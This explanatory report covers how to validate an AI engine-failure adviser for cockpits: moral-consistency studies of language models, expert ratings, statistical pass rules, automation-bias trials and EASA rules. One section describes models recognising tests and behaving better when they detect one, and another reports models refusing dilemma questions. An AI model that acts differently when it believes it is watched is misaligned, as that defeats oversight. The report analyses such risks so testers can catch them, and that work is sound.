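Trivial edits had no measurable effect, since they changed no more verdicts than repeating the run did. Changing the point of view had a much larger effect, although two reviewers who checked 100 of the altered posts found the central conflict intact in all of them. Moving the instructions had about as large an effect, even though they contain no moral facts. Reddit quarrels are very different from engine faults, and newer models have replaced the four tested. But the finding is a good reason to test the adviser with the exact prompt layout it will use in service, and to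 repeat the test if that layout changes.

Newer models may be less affected by rewording. Madur found that all five models, including GPT-5.5, gave the same verdict on both versions of a scenario in at least nine of ten paraphrased pairs. With only ten pairs, though, nine matches are compatible with a true consistency rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

The test should also change facts that ought to make no difference, such as the passengers' nationality. Madur did this with ten sets of three scenarios, with the scenarios in each set differing only in the people involved. With reasoning turned off, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts in three of the ten sets and GPT-5.5 in two. If even one of the engine adviser's recommendations changed with the passengers' nationality, that would call for an investigation, however good the adviser's average score was.

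### Rating choices when experts disagree

Experts can rate every option in a scenario as acceptable, acceptable with reservations, or unacceptable, rather than marking one as correct. They should use only what the crew could have known at the time, and should not know whether a pilot or the adviser made a choice. Since a language model's prose is often easy to recognise, someone should first rewrite all the choices in the same short form.

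The ratings are of little use if the experts don't agree, and raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose two experts each accept 90 of 100 recommendations. They both accept 85, both reject five, and disagree on ten. They agree 90% of the time, but of the 15 recommendations that at least one expert rejected, they agree on only five. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

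κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two people who each accepted 90% at random would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha extends the same idea to any number of raters and can be used when some ratings are missing. On an ordered scale, it can also give more weight to a disagreement between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" than to one between neighbouring grades.

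Raters usually agree more when the categories are coarser. In the study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, two people sorted 100 free-text answers into five kinds of verdict, with a kappa of 0.57. Kappa rose to 0.76 when only the narrator's guilt or innocence counted. A panel for the engine adviser might likewise agree on which advice is unacceptable without agreeing on which of two airports is better, and the safety argument depends mainly on agreement about unacceptable advice.

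A single agreement figure can hide a group of hard cases. Alpha across Madur's five models was 0.78 for all 100 scenarios but 0.08 for the 21 on which they disagreed. The drop is partly due to selection, because choosing scenarios on which at least one of five models dissents limits alpha to about 0.2 at most. With reasoning on, agreement appeared to improve on those 21 scenarios but barely changed over all 100. The improvement could be an artefact, since scenarios chosen for disagreement in one run tend to show less of it in the next. No panel of ethicists checked the scenarios, so the models could agree and all be wrong.

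When experts disagree, the testers should find out why. For example, if the scenario omits the fuel state and each expert assumed a different figure, the testers should add the figure and collect new ratings. If the experts agree on the facts but weigh a duty differently, forcing a consensus would hide the disagreement. The testers should instead accept either option and check whether the adviser tells the crew that the choice is disputed.

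Disputed scenarios need separate reporting because the adviser can hardly fail them. If 30 of 100 scenarios are disputed and the adviser makes five unacceptable choices, its score is 95%, but it has failed 7% of the scenarios on which experts agree. Panels also need to be fairly large. If 80% of all qualified pilots would accept an option, a panel of ten would give it fewer than eight votes about a third of the time.

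### Choosing and scoring prohibited actions

Some choices are bad enough that good choices elsewhere shouldn't compensate for them. Suppose one adviser makes 388 acceptable choices out of 400 but recommends a prohibited action four times, while another makes 380 acceptable choices and never recommends a prohibited action. The first has a higher rate of acceptable choices, 97% against 95%, but should still fail. The pass rule therefore needs both a minimum rate of acceptable choices and a separate limit on prohibited ones.

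Writing the list of prohibitions is difficult. De Morais and colleagues give the example "never intentionally degrade critical flight systems". Taken literally, that rule would forbid the Cessna handbook's procedure for an electrical fire, which includes switching off the main power and avionics. Even "never shut down the only working engine" has an exception if that engine is on fire. Experts should look for a legitimate exception to each proposed rule within the operating domain, and narrow or drop the rule if they find one. They should also look for situations in which every available action breaks some rule. Otherwise, any monitor that enforces the list will block good advice.

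The test must include scenarios in which a prohibited action appears to offer an advantage. If an adviser recommends no prohibited actions in 400 independent cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of such recommendations is 0.75%. But if a prohibited action appeared to offer an advantage in only 40 of those cases, the bound for such cases is 7.2%.

### A comparison with pilots

For the remaining choices, a tester can use a non-inferiority test to check whether the adviser does nearly as well as pilots. The starting assumption is that the adviser is worse by at least an agreed margin, and the results have to rule this out. Finding "no significant difference" is not enough, because a small test will often miss a difference even when the adviser is much worse.

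Suppose pilots and the adviser both make acceptable choices 95% of the time, and the margin is five percentage points. The tester wants at most a 2.5% chance of passing an adviser that is five points worse, and a 90% chance (the power) of passing one that is equally good. The normal distribution gives multipliers of 1.960 for the first requirement and 1.282 for the second, so the number of decisions in each group is

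*n* = (1.960 + 1.282)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05) / 0.05² ≈ 400.

If the pilots make 380 acceptable choices out of 400 and the adviser makes 376, the adviser is one percentage point worse, with a 95% interval from 4.2 points worse to 2.2 points better. The adviser passes because even 4.2 points worse is within the margin. If it made only 372 acceptable choices, the interval would extend to 5.3 points worse and it would fail.

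| Change to the plan | Decisions needed per group |
|---|---|
| None | 400 |
| The adviser's true rate is 94% | 683 |
| The margin is two points | 2,496 |
| Both groups face the same scenarios, and only one of the two chooses acceptably in 5% of them | 211 |

The 400 decisions must be independent. If 40 pilots answer ten scenarios each, and answers from the same pilot have a correlation of 0.1, their 400 answers provide about as much information as 210 independent ones. With 36 decisions per group, the number of pilots in De Morais's studies, the same formula gives a margin of about 17 points.

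A five-point margin also allows the rate of unacceptable choices to double, from 5% to 10%, which might be tolerable for the choice between two adequate airports but not for engine shutdowns. Every new version needs to be compared with the original pilot results rather than with the previous version. Otherwise, three updates that each lost almost five points could all pass and leave the adviser with close to 80% acceptable choices.

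### Are pilots the right standard?

Pilots make mistakes, and their choices also depend on wording. In two of De Morais's scenarios, 600 people are in danger, and the options have the same consequences in both. All the pilots gambled when the certain option was described as "400 people will die", but De Morais and colleagues report that only 43% gambled when it was described as saving 200. More than half the pilots seem to have reversed their choice. If the majority answer defined the right choice, the right choice would change with the wording.

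It is better for one group to define acceptable conduct and another to provide the comparison. An expert panel with time to think sets the ratings, and a different group of pilots makes decisions under realistic time pressure. The panel then rates the pilots' choices by the same standard as the adviser's, which shows how often working pilots fall short of it. If the pilots choose acceptably only 85% of the time, a five-point margin alone would accept an adviser that did so just over 80% of the time. An absolute minimum would prevent that, though setting it too high could exclude an adviser that outperforms current crews.

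Following the rules isn't a sufficient standard either, because a pilot in command in the United States may depart from operating rules as far as an in-flight emergency requires. An airliner that takes off with full tanks may be above its maximum landing weight for hours, and crews normally burn or dump fuel before landing. With an uncontrolled fire on board, they would land overweight at once. A test can pair these two situations, so that landing overweight is wrong in one scenario and right in the other. An adviser that always obeyed the weight limit would get half the scenarios right, as would one that always ignored it.

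### Stated values, enacted choices and models that recognise tests

An adviser might answer that passenger safety always comes before cost, then rank airports by cost. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction in economics between stated and revealed preferences to this problem. Stated preferences are the principles a model endorses in general terms, and revealed preferences are the patterns in its choices when a situation forces a trade-off.

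In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared how 24 models ranked values with how they chose in dilemmas. Each model ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by choosing between them in pairs. The team derived a second ranking from the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas, then calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

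The correlation depended heavily on which answers the team allowed. It was about 0.2 when Llama-3.1-405B had to pick one value from each pair. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions and the team left those answers out of the ranking. When the dilemmas also allowed these answers, the correlation fell to zero or below for many models because they so often declined to choose. Forced choices can therefore produce apparent preferences that a model does not hold firmly. For the engine adviser, "depends" may be a good answer if it names the missing fact, but a bad one if the crew have only two minutes left.

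Even the revealed preferences in this study were answers to written dilemmas. A closer test of the adviser would give it simulated cockpit data in which cost and safety conflict, without mentioning values, and record what it recommends.

A model may also detect that a written dilemma is a test. Some language models' written reasoning has included remarks that a scenario looks artificial, and if a model behaves better when it detects a test, its results won't hold in service. The format alone can have a large effect. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models only the post, without asking for a verdict, the share of answers that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38% to 9%. This doesn't show that the models had detected a test, because giving advice and passing judgment are different tasks, and a second model had to classify the free-text answers.

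A tester can measure the problem by presenting the same 200 incidents twice, once as exam questions and once as a stream of cockpit data in the format used in service. If the adviser makes four unacceptable choices in the first format and 16 in the second, the exam result understates its failure rate by a factor of four. To find out whether recognition is the cause, the tester can keep the format fixed and randomly label each case as a test or a live flight. A change in the advice would show that the label affects it. If the advice stays the same, the adviser may still have ignored the label and recognised the test in some other way.

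### EASA's ethics assessment and survey

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA tells applicants to carry out an ethics-based assessment of any system that uses machine learning. It adapts a European Commission expert group's list, which covers human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental effects, and accountability. Applicants have to make users aware that they are dealing with AI, comply with data protection law, analyse the environmental impact, and identify the new skills users will need.

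Some ethical requirements can be tested directly. EASA does not accept systems that could manipulate their users or make them over-reliant, and it expects tests to verify that users can still oversee the system. Its objective on unfair bias applies only to the extent that the bias could harm performance or safety. None of the eight ethics objectives specifically requires a test of what a system recommends when duties conflict, so a system could meet all eight without being tested on a case like the rescue dilemma.

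AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) lists ethics among the subjects of the agency's proposed guidance. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, outlines a revision that would move over-reliance into the guidance on human factors. It also links the ethics objectives to the parts of the EU's AI Act on risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight.

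EASA has also surveyed aviation professionals. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports that 231 people rated eight hypothetical cases for comfort, trust and acceptance on a scale from 1 to 7. The overall mean was 4.4. A system that could take over and start a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away, scored 4.46, and 4.27 for acceptance. Respondents were least comfortable with a system that would replace controllers and erode their skills. For a system that works alongside a human, 39% said the organisation that deploys it should be accountable, and only 6% said the human user should be.

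According to the survey's summary, two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one case, but the count given later, 171 out of 231, is 74%. Fairly low opposition to each case could produce that figure. If respondents rejected each of the eight cases independently at a rate of about 15.5%, 74% would reject at least one. The sample was also self-selected, and about three-quarters of the respondents worked directly with AI.

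Berlenga states that the survey concerned people's views of AI as a tool, not the ethics of AI as a moral agent. Its results therefore can't be used to mark the adviser's choices right or wrong. They could still help testers choose scenarios, because respondents' objections covered data protection, accountability and human control as well as safety.

### Measuring attempts to improve alignment

De Morais and colleagues propose several remedies for the misalignment they describe. Expert pilots would rate a model's answers, and developers would train it further to favour the answers the pilots preferred. Developers would also give the model written duties taken from handbooks and regulations, and turn the strictest prohibitions into rules that software can enforce. Aviation experts would keep trying to provoke bad advice from the model (red-teaming). The proposals are sensible, but the team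 tested none of them, and similar remedies have had mixed results elsewhere.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* describes a model trained on moral arguments that it scored itself. After training, 6.6% of its verdicts changed with the order of the options, down from 14.3%. But it accepted the user's framing of a problem in 7.5% of answers, up from 5.2%, and an increase also appeared when a separate model judged the answers. It sided with whichever party told the story in 44% of cases, compared with 45% before training. An adviser trained in this way might give more consistent advice but agree more readily with a captain who suggests that the problem is only a faulty sensor.

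Four worked examples in the prompt made the model about as consistent without any training, but with worse side effects. It accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts and called 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios impossible to resolve, up from five. Written duties may not work as intended either. When Mahajan and colleagues put a model's own ranking of values into its system prompt, its choices often matched the ranking less well than before. A short list of specific duties might do better, since a rule about engine shutdowns is less vague than a ranking of 16 general values, but a developer would have to demonstrate that it does.

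Each remedy therefore needs a before-and-after test on scenarios that nobody used to develop it. Suppose the developer adds written duties to the prompt and runs both versions on 300 new scenarios. The new version corrects 18 unacceptable choices and introduces six. If the duties had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. Experts should still examine the six new failures, because one prohibited action among them could outweigh the 18 corrections. Testing a third version, with an equally long prompt that contains no duties, would show whether the duties caused the improvement rather than the prompt's added length.

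Tests should also count refusals. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) tested fine-tuned models on dilemmas in which a driverless car must harm either its passengers or pedestrians. In the first trials, models often refused to answer because of their built-in safety mechanisms. A refusal may be harmless in a chat about ethics, but a crew with a failing engine would lose time and get no help.

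Red-teaming finds failures but doesn't measure how common they are. If experts provoke 40 bad recommendations from one version and 10 from the next, the second version may be better, or the experts may have had less time or fewer new ideas. For a fair comparison, experts who have tested neither version should spend equal time on both without knowing which is which.

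## How does validation change when a pilot or controller makes the final decision?

When the captain makes the final decision, a tester has to validate the crew and the engine adviser together, because the advice affects the flight only if the crew follow it. They may reject bad advice or ignore good advice, so a score for the adviser alone doesn't show how often the aircraft ends up on the wrong course.

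### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

The tester also needs to measure the share of wrong recommendations that crews accept and the share of right ones that they reject. People often accept wrong advice because of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them.

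Each rate should be calculated only over the cases where the event it measures could occur. If crews follow 12 wrong recommendations out of 1,000 recommendations in total, the rate over all recommendations is 1.2%. But if only 20 of the 1,000 were wrong, crews followed 60% of the wrong ones.

In this invented example, the supplier replaces the adviser with one that gives wrong advice half as often. Crews are assumed to decide well when they reject wrong advice and badly when they reject right advice.

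| 2,000 warnings | Wrong advice | Accepted | Right advice | Rejected | Bad decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old adviser | 200 | 20% | 1,800 | 2% | 40 + 36 = 76 |
| New adviser, checked as before | 100 | 20% | 1,900 | 2% | 20 + 38 = 58 |
| New adviser, checked less | 100 | 60% | 1,900 | 1% | 60 + 19 = 79 |

If crews check the new adviser less because it is usually right, the improvement can disappear. If they accepted 80% of its wrong advice, they would make 99 bad decisions, compared with the original 76. If crews reject 1% of its right advice, the new adviser is an improvement only while they accept less than 57% of its wrong advice.

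### How often people follow wrong advice

Some of the most detailed figures long predate language models. *Automation*, Skitka's report on NASA-funded research, describes an experiment in which 80 students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for 100 events. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid missed six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

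Students with the aid still followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. They also missed 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without the aid. Yet they scored higher overall, 88.7 out of 100 against 83.7, because the aid helped with the other 88 events. Judging by the scores, it raised accuracy from 82% to 94% on those 88 and lowered it from 99% to 47% on the 12 where it failed. At those rates, the aid would do more harm than good if it failed on more than about one event in five. That calculation counts all events equally, although missing one engine fire would be worse than missing many gauge readings.

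Skitka then tested possible remedies on 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no measurable difference, and neither did telling students to verify the aid's directions or displaying the word "Verify" on the screen. Teaching students about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but did not reduce missed events. The second student also had arithmetic to do, which may have limited how much they could help. But Skitka reports that a parallel study of professional pilots also found the bias in two-person crews.

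More recent experiments with pilots are small. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) had 32 airline pilots choose diversion airports in a simulator. In one scenario, Hamburg had closed and the system's first recommendation was Hanover, the usual alternative. The system did not account for other flights diverting there. Six of the eight pilots who received recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of eight who had the same table of airports without AI support. The team's one-sided test gives a *p* of 0.02 and a two-sided test gives 0.04, which is only moderate evidence because the team compared three versions of the system with the plain table. The system was also a hand-tuned scoring formula, not a learned model.

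*Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight* (Friesen, Borst and colleagues, 2022) compared three displays that eight helicopter pilots used to plan routes around bad weather. When a situation fell outside the system's design limits, pilots found the best solution in 6 of 16 cases with a display that suggested a route, compared with 14 of 16 with a plain map and 14 of 16 with a display that showed which routes were possible without suggesting one. The pilots still preferred the display that suggested a route, so a satisfaction survey would have favoured the display that led to the worst results in these situations.

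People can also be too sceptical. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy on an identification task. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may explain part of the difference from Skitka's 65%. These rates vary too much for a developer to apply one from another task to the engine adviser.

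### The LISA study

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) notes that research on automation bias in modern AI-driven workplaces remains limited. One exception in aviation is *A Pilot Study*, a simulator study that Arnold, Robertson and colleagues presented in 2025. They randomly assigned 23 volunteer pilots to one of two assistants without telling them which was the new one. The 11 pilots in the control group had Claude 3 Opus, a language model that could retrieve passages from aircraft manuals, flying videos and runway documents, but answered only when asked. The others had LISA (Lightweight Interaction and Storytelling Archive), which compares the aircraft's state with past accidents and gives short warnings unprompted.

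Both scenarios recreated the conditions of fatal accidents, with a heavily loaded single-engine Beech G36 at a hot mountain airport. In the first, the engine had partly failed, and the only sign was a reading of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650. Pilots passed only if they abandoned the take-off. In the second, the engine worked normally, but pilots had to set the flaps correctly and climb over the mountains, and they had two attempts to do so.

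| Scenario | Passed with the language model | Passed with LISA |
|---|---|---|
| Partial engine failure | 0% | 80% |
| Climb over the mountains | 36% | 100% |

The study does not report the size of the LISA group. Subtracting 11 from 23 leaves 12, but no whole number out of 12 gives 80%. A group of 10 would fit, and the exclusion of pilots who declined to fly could explain the difference. If the group had 10 pilots, the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance alone would be about 0.0002 in the first scenario and 0.004 in the second. Even a small study can detect a difference this large, but its estimate of the rate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 94% around the 80%.

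Nine of the 11 control pilots did not consult the language model in the second scenario, apparently because they had lost trust in it after the first. The other two asked about flaps, and both crashed after the model gave an answer that suited most training aircraft but was wrong for the G36. The error was much like the Piper cowl flap mistakes that Yuan and colleagues found.

Arnold and colleagues say that the language model led directly to these two crashes. The explanation is plausible, but five of the nine pilots who never consulted it also crashed. If the advice had made no difference, there would still have been a 38% chance that both pilots who asked for it were among the seven who crashed. Most pilots already held the same mistaken belief about the flaps. Two acceptances out of two are also too few to estimate how often pilots would follow such advice, since they are compatible with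 any acceptance rate above about 34%.

The study also had no group without an assistant, so it can't show whether the language model was worse than no help. LISA's success is better supported, but its warnings drew on the national accident archive, and the scenarios recreated accidents from the same archive. The scenarios also tested LISA only where its advice was useful. A pilot who has learned to obey its short, timely warnings might also obey a wrong one, which the study didn't test.

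### A trial with crews

A sound trial would compare crews with and without the adviser. Suppose 40 two-pilot crews each fly in both conditions, half starting with the adviser and half without. This crossover design prevents practice or tiredness from favouring one condition, and lets the tester compare each crew with itself. A crew would recognise an emergency it had just flown, so the tester needs pairs of equally difficult scenarios and should vary which one is flown with the adviser.

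Some studies already test each pilot under every condition being compared. *ATCion* (2026) tested three ways of displaying air traffic control messages on the same 12 pilots, whose experience ranged from zero to 1,300 hours in command. Twelve pilots are too few to measure how often a rare mistake occurs. FlightGlobal describes a trial in which 24 US Air Force test pilot students flew a Learjet 25 with and without an AI assistant, but the results were still pending.

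The tester has to plant wrong advice, because the adviser may not make a mistake during the trial. The planted errors should be ones the adviser made in earlier tests, since an invented error may be too easy to spot. They should also be rare, but an adviser that is wrong 1% of the time would make only about four errors in 400 recommendations. A workable compromise is to give each crew a long run of correct advice, then one wrong recommendation near the end of its flights with the adviser.

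If 12 of the 40 crews accepted the wrong recommendation, the rate would be 30%, with a 95% interval of about 18% to 45%. The flights without the adviser show how many crews would have made the same mistake anyway, as one of Zhang's eight pilots did with the plain table. Supporting the earlier assumption that crews miss at most one wrong recommendation in ten would require 29 crews, all of whom caught the error.

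Time pressure affects how people use advice, so trials need to make it realistic. In Zhang's least urgent scenario, nearly all the pilots came up with their own options, but in the scenario where a passenger had a heart attack, many considered only the first airport on the list. A trial without time pressure would probably underestimate how often crews accept wrong advice.

Crews in the trial should also differ in experience and fly the aircraft types on which the airline will use the adviser. Evaluators should report results for each type separately. PsyPost's *Cognitive reflection linked to better decisions in aviation emergencies* reports that airline pilots who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking made better decisions in a simulator, and that flight experience helped pilots with lower scores most. A trial that recruited only test pilots could therefore be a poor guide to how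 ordinary airline crews would perform.

Assessors should judge each decision without knowing whether the adviser was involved, as in a comparison between pilots and the adviser alone. Someone else therefore has to remove the adviser's screen and any mention of it from the record first. The tester separately notes how long the decision took and whether the crew followed the advice.

### Participants who expect errors

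Volunteers in a study of an AI adviser will probably suspect that some of its advice is wrong, so they may check every recommendation. Few people keep that up for years with a system that is nearly always right. Even one planted error makes a crew more suspicious for the rest of the session. Participants would then catch a larger share of the AI's errors in the trial than pilots or controllers would in service.

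The gap could be large for the engine adviser. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year for 40 years would receive about three engine warnings at the rate used earlier, one per 10,000 hours. If the adviser is wrong 1% of the time, about one pilot in 30 would ever receive wrong advice. Most pilots would form their opinion of it in training, where it might never have failed.

If a controller receives 200 suggestions in a shift and 1% are wrong, the controller encounters about two errors per shift and can learn what they look like. Testers can therefore use a realistic error rate more easily with controllers than with pilots.

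To reduce suspicion, testers can recruit crews for a general study of cockpit procedures, mix the adviser with other new displays, and wait until afterwards to explain the planted error. An ethics board would have to approve this partial disclosure. Testers could also tell a random half of the crews to expect an error. If the warned crews caught 90% of the errors and the others caught 60%, then 60% would be the better estimate of the share crews would catch in service.

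### Changes over months of use

A session of an hour or two can't show how crews behave after a year with the adviser. In experiments on simple tasks with lay users, Zhang found that people were especially prone to over-rely on AI after repeated interactions and when decisions were difficult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work or if they had a favourable attitude towards AI.

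Pilots may also lose the skill they need to check the AI's advice. A crew who no longer diagnose engine faults themselves will have more trouble noticing a wrong diagnosis, and will be worse off when the system is unavailable. In a short trial, pilots still have the skills they built up before the system was introduced, so they catch a larger share of its errors than they will later.

Inside Science describes a method that could help measure this loss. Researchers had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation, introduced failures, graded the pilots' performance and asked them every two minutes what they were thinking about. An airline could test crews without the engine adviser before introducing it and every six months afterwards. Testing comparable crews who never use the adviser would show how much of any decline has another cause.

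### Why pilots want help, and on what terms

The case for AI assistance is strongest when crews have a lot to do and little time. Stanford University (2026) describes an assistant that can return guidance within seconds from checklists and manuals that pilots would normally have to page through. *Human-AI Collaboration in Air Traffic Control* (Rodrigues, 2025) suggests that AI could process large amounts of data and help controllers understand complex traffic.

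In Zhang's experiment, pilots using any of the three AI versions chose an airport after an engine failure 85 to 119 seconds faster on average than those using a plain table without AI, although the evidence was weaker for the version that only gave recommendations. That version brought no clear gain in the more urgent medical emergency, perhaps because pilots had to check its advice before using it. Thirty of the 32 pilots said the main benefit was having the relevant information in one place, which the plain table also provided.

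The European and international pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA accept AI as an aid but want to limit its authority. Their joint paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, argues that a system should present only options, never a fixed outcome, and show how it selected them and its confidence in each. The pilot must decide which option to use, if any, and be able to override any resulting action. The associations also consider "black box" AI, whose decision-making nobody can trace, unsuitable for safety systems, which seems to exclude current language models.

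Offering pilots options doesn't necessarily prevent automation bias. Zhang's system recommended up to three airports, showed its criteria and let pilots change them, yet six of eight pilots still chose its first suggestion when it was a poor one. When the system highlighted only possible problems and made no recommendations, four of eight made the poor choice, but a difference this small could be due to chance. A red mark for a slightly wet runway put some pilots off Berlin, even though they considered the runway fine. Friesen's display of possible routes did much better, so validation should also test how a system presents options. It should also check that the system's stated confidence levels are accurate, so that about nine in ten of the options marked 90% certain turn out to be right.

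In *New Aeromedical Study Raises Critical Safety Concerns Over Proposed Reduced Crew Operations* (2025), the American pilots' union ALPA calls two well-trained and rested pilots the most important safety feature of an airline flight, and opposes plans to leave one pilot at the controls during cruise. The union also has jobs to protect, but its objection matters for validation because results from two-pilot crews don't show how well one pilot would catch the AI adviser's errors. A single-pilot operation would therefore need its own trial.

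### A workable role for the human

EASA asks for the human "in the loop" to have a clear and workable role, including training, responsibility, alerts, and the means to override the system and recover, because having a human there is not enough. It also asks whether the person could realistically perform that role in abnormal operations.

A trial can test whether crews have time to check the adviser's recommendation. Suppose they need 90 seconds to compare it with the gauges and the checklist, but the emergency allows only 60. Most crews would have to accept or reject the advice without completing the check, so the developer could not count the check as a safeguard in the safety argument. The developer might display the oil pressure and the relevant checklist line beside the recommendation, then repeat the trial to see whether crews finish in time and catch more of the planted errors.

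## What evidence do aviation regulators ask for?

A developer who has tested the engine adviser with crews still has to satisfy a regulator. The adviser must meet the ordinary safety rules, including the limits on how often failure conditions may occur per flight hour, but neither Europe nor the United States yet has binding aviation rules specific to AI. EASA has published advice and a first set of proposed rules. The FAA agrees on the evidence project by project, and an industry committee is still drafting a standard that both authorities might accept.

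### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's main guidance is its 2024 concept paper, known as Issue 02. The paper is advisory, and meeting its objectives does not guarantee approval. But EASA can refer to it in a Certification Review Item, which sets out how one project must deal with a new or unusual issue, and the advice can then become a condition of that project's approval.

The paper centers on learning assurance. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, from requirements down to code and back up through tests. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. The table shows the steps applied to the engine adviser.

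| Step | Evidence EASA asks for | For the engine adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | The intended function and the conditions of use | One aircraft type in cruise, with the range of each engine reading |
| Data | Requirements for completeness, accuracy and correct labels, with checks that the data meet them | Incidents in which mechanics established the fault, with separate sets for training and testing |
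| Training | A record that leads from the raw data to each version of the model | The reports, settings and training runs behind the current version |
| Verification | Results on independent data, a numerical limit on how much worse the model does on new inputs, and tests with noisy or unusual inputs | The failure rate on new incidents, and whether a slightly noisy gauge changes the advice |
| Installation | Proof that moving the model to the aircraft's computer has not made it worse | A comparison of the onboard version with the tested one |
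| Explanation | Enough information for engineers to investigate an output and for users to act on it | The gauge readings and checklist line behind "divert" |
| Monitoring | Recorded data for safety monitoring and accident investigation | Each warning, the advice and what the crew did |

A company that trains a small network on its own data can produce all of this. A company that builds its adviser on another firm's language model will probably be unable to complete the data and training steps. If it trains the model further on 5,000 incident reports, it can document those reports, but not the much larger body of text from which the model learned most of its information about engines. The company would have to use testing to establish the numerical limit on new inputs, because the theoretical bounds are useless for a model of that size.

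EASA also restricts which systems it will consider. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will initially accept only models trained offline by supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer. It will not accept learned components at assurance levels A or B, which correspond to catastrophic and hazardous failure conditions. A learned component doesn't get a lower level merely because it is a small part of a larger system.

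These limits could rule out the engine adviser however well it does in tests. If its advice could lead a crew to shut down a healthy engine while the other is failing, the failure condition would be at least hazardous, and the developer would have to stop the adviser from recommending shutdowns.

### What EASA's newer proposals would cover

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that should maintain the current level of safety. AIN reports that they cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that learn from data.

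The proposal applies to levels 1 and 2, and to supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. It leaves generative systems, including language models, for later. The aviation blog 120magl lists generative AI and reinforcement learning among the future technologies for which the rulemaking is meant to prepare. The proposal covers the engine adviser's level of authority, 1B, but not the technique it uses.

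The specifications are also generic, so they don't settle how an aircraft manufacturer, an airline or an air traffic control provider must apply them. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that a second proposal will link them to existing aviation regulations, and AIN reported that it was due in 2026. Comments on the first proposal closed in March, and the second had not appeared when *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on EASA's plans in September. The agency's recent consultations do not include it either, as the amendments proposed since July concern environmental rules and certification specifications for large aeroplanes.

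EASA released a draft of its next concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. Like Issue 02, it is guidance rather than a rule. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and facts. It also extends the guidance to level 3.

The draft's implications for language models are less clear. EASA doesn't mention them in its announcement, but says the draft completes the technical scope of its AI roadmap. Issue 02 had included language models in that scope, under "hybrid AI", but left them to later issues. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA still listed them among the "emerging technologies" to discuss at its AI event that month. Ryan reports that the event included sessions on language-model research. Developers therefore can't assume that the draft settles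 what evidence a language model needs.

### The industry standard that is still a draft

Regulators often accept an industry standard instead of writing technical requirements themselves. The FAA and EASA both accept DO-178C for software, so manufacturers don't have to produce two different sets of evidence. The proposed equivalent for machine learning is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, has been working on AI since 2019. Its standard would be voluntary, but an authority could recognise it as an acceptable way to show compliance.

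Under SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the developer first does a conventional analysis of what could go wrong. If the analysis calls for an assurance level above C, the developer can't use the standard. Otherwise, the developer treats the model and the processing of its data as one unit, and the severity of a failure determines which objectives that unit must meet. Existing standards still apply to the software and hardware that run the model, and the developer must also check that the installed model performs as well as the trained one.

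The first edition covers only supervised learning with models that stay fixed in service. That would exclude most current language models, because their training usually includes reinforcement learning. The edition also leaves out information security and human factors, so a developer could meet every objective without measuring how often crews accept wrong advice. The committee is preparing separate reports on both subjects.

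The committee's presentation describes a deployed model as either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. It also equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and with the acceptance of some error. Together, these statements imply that a model can give some wrong answers and still be "correct" if it meets its threshold. A model that is wrong in 1% of cases could pass if the threshold is 2% and fail if it is 0.5%, so qualification depends heavily on who chooses the threshold and how convincingly a test shows that the model meets it.

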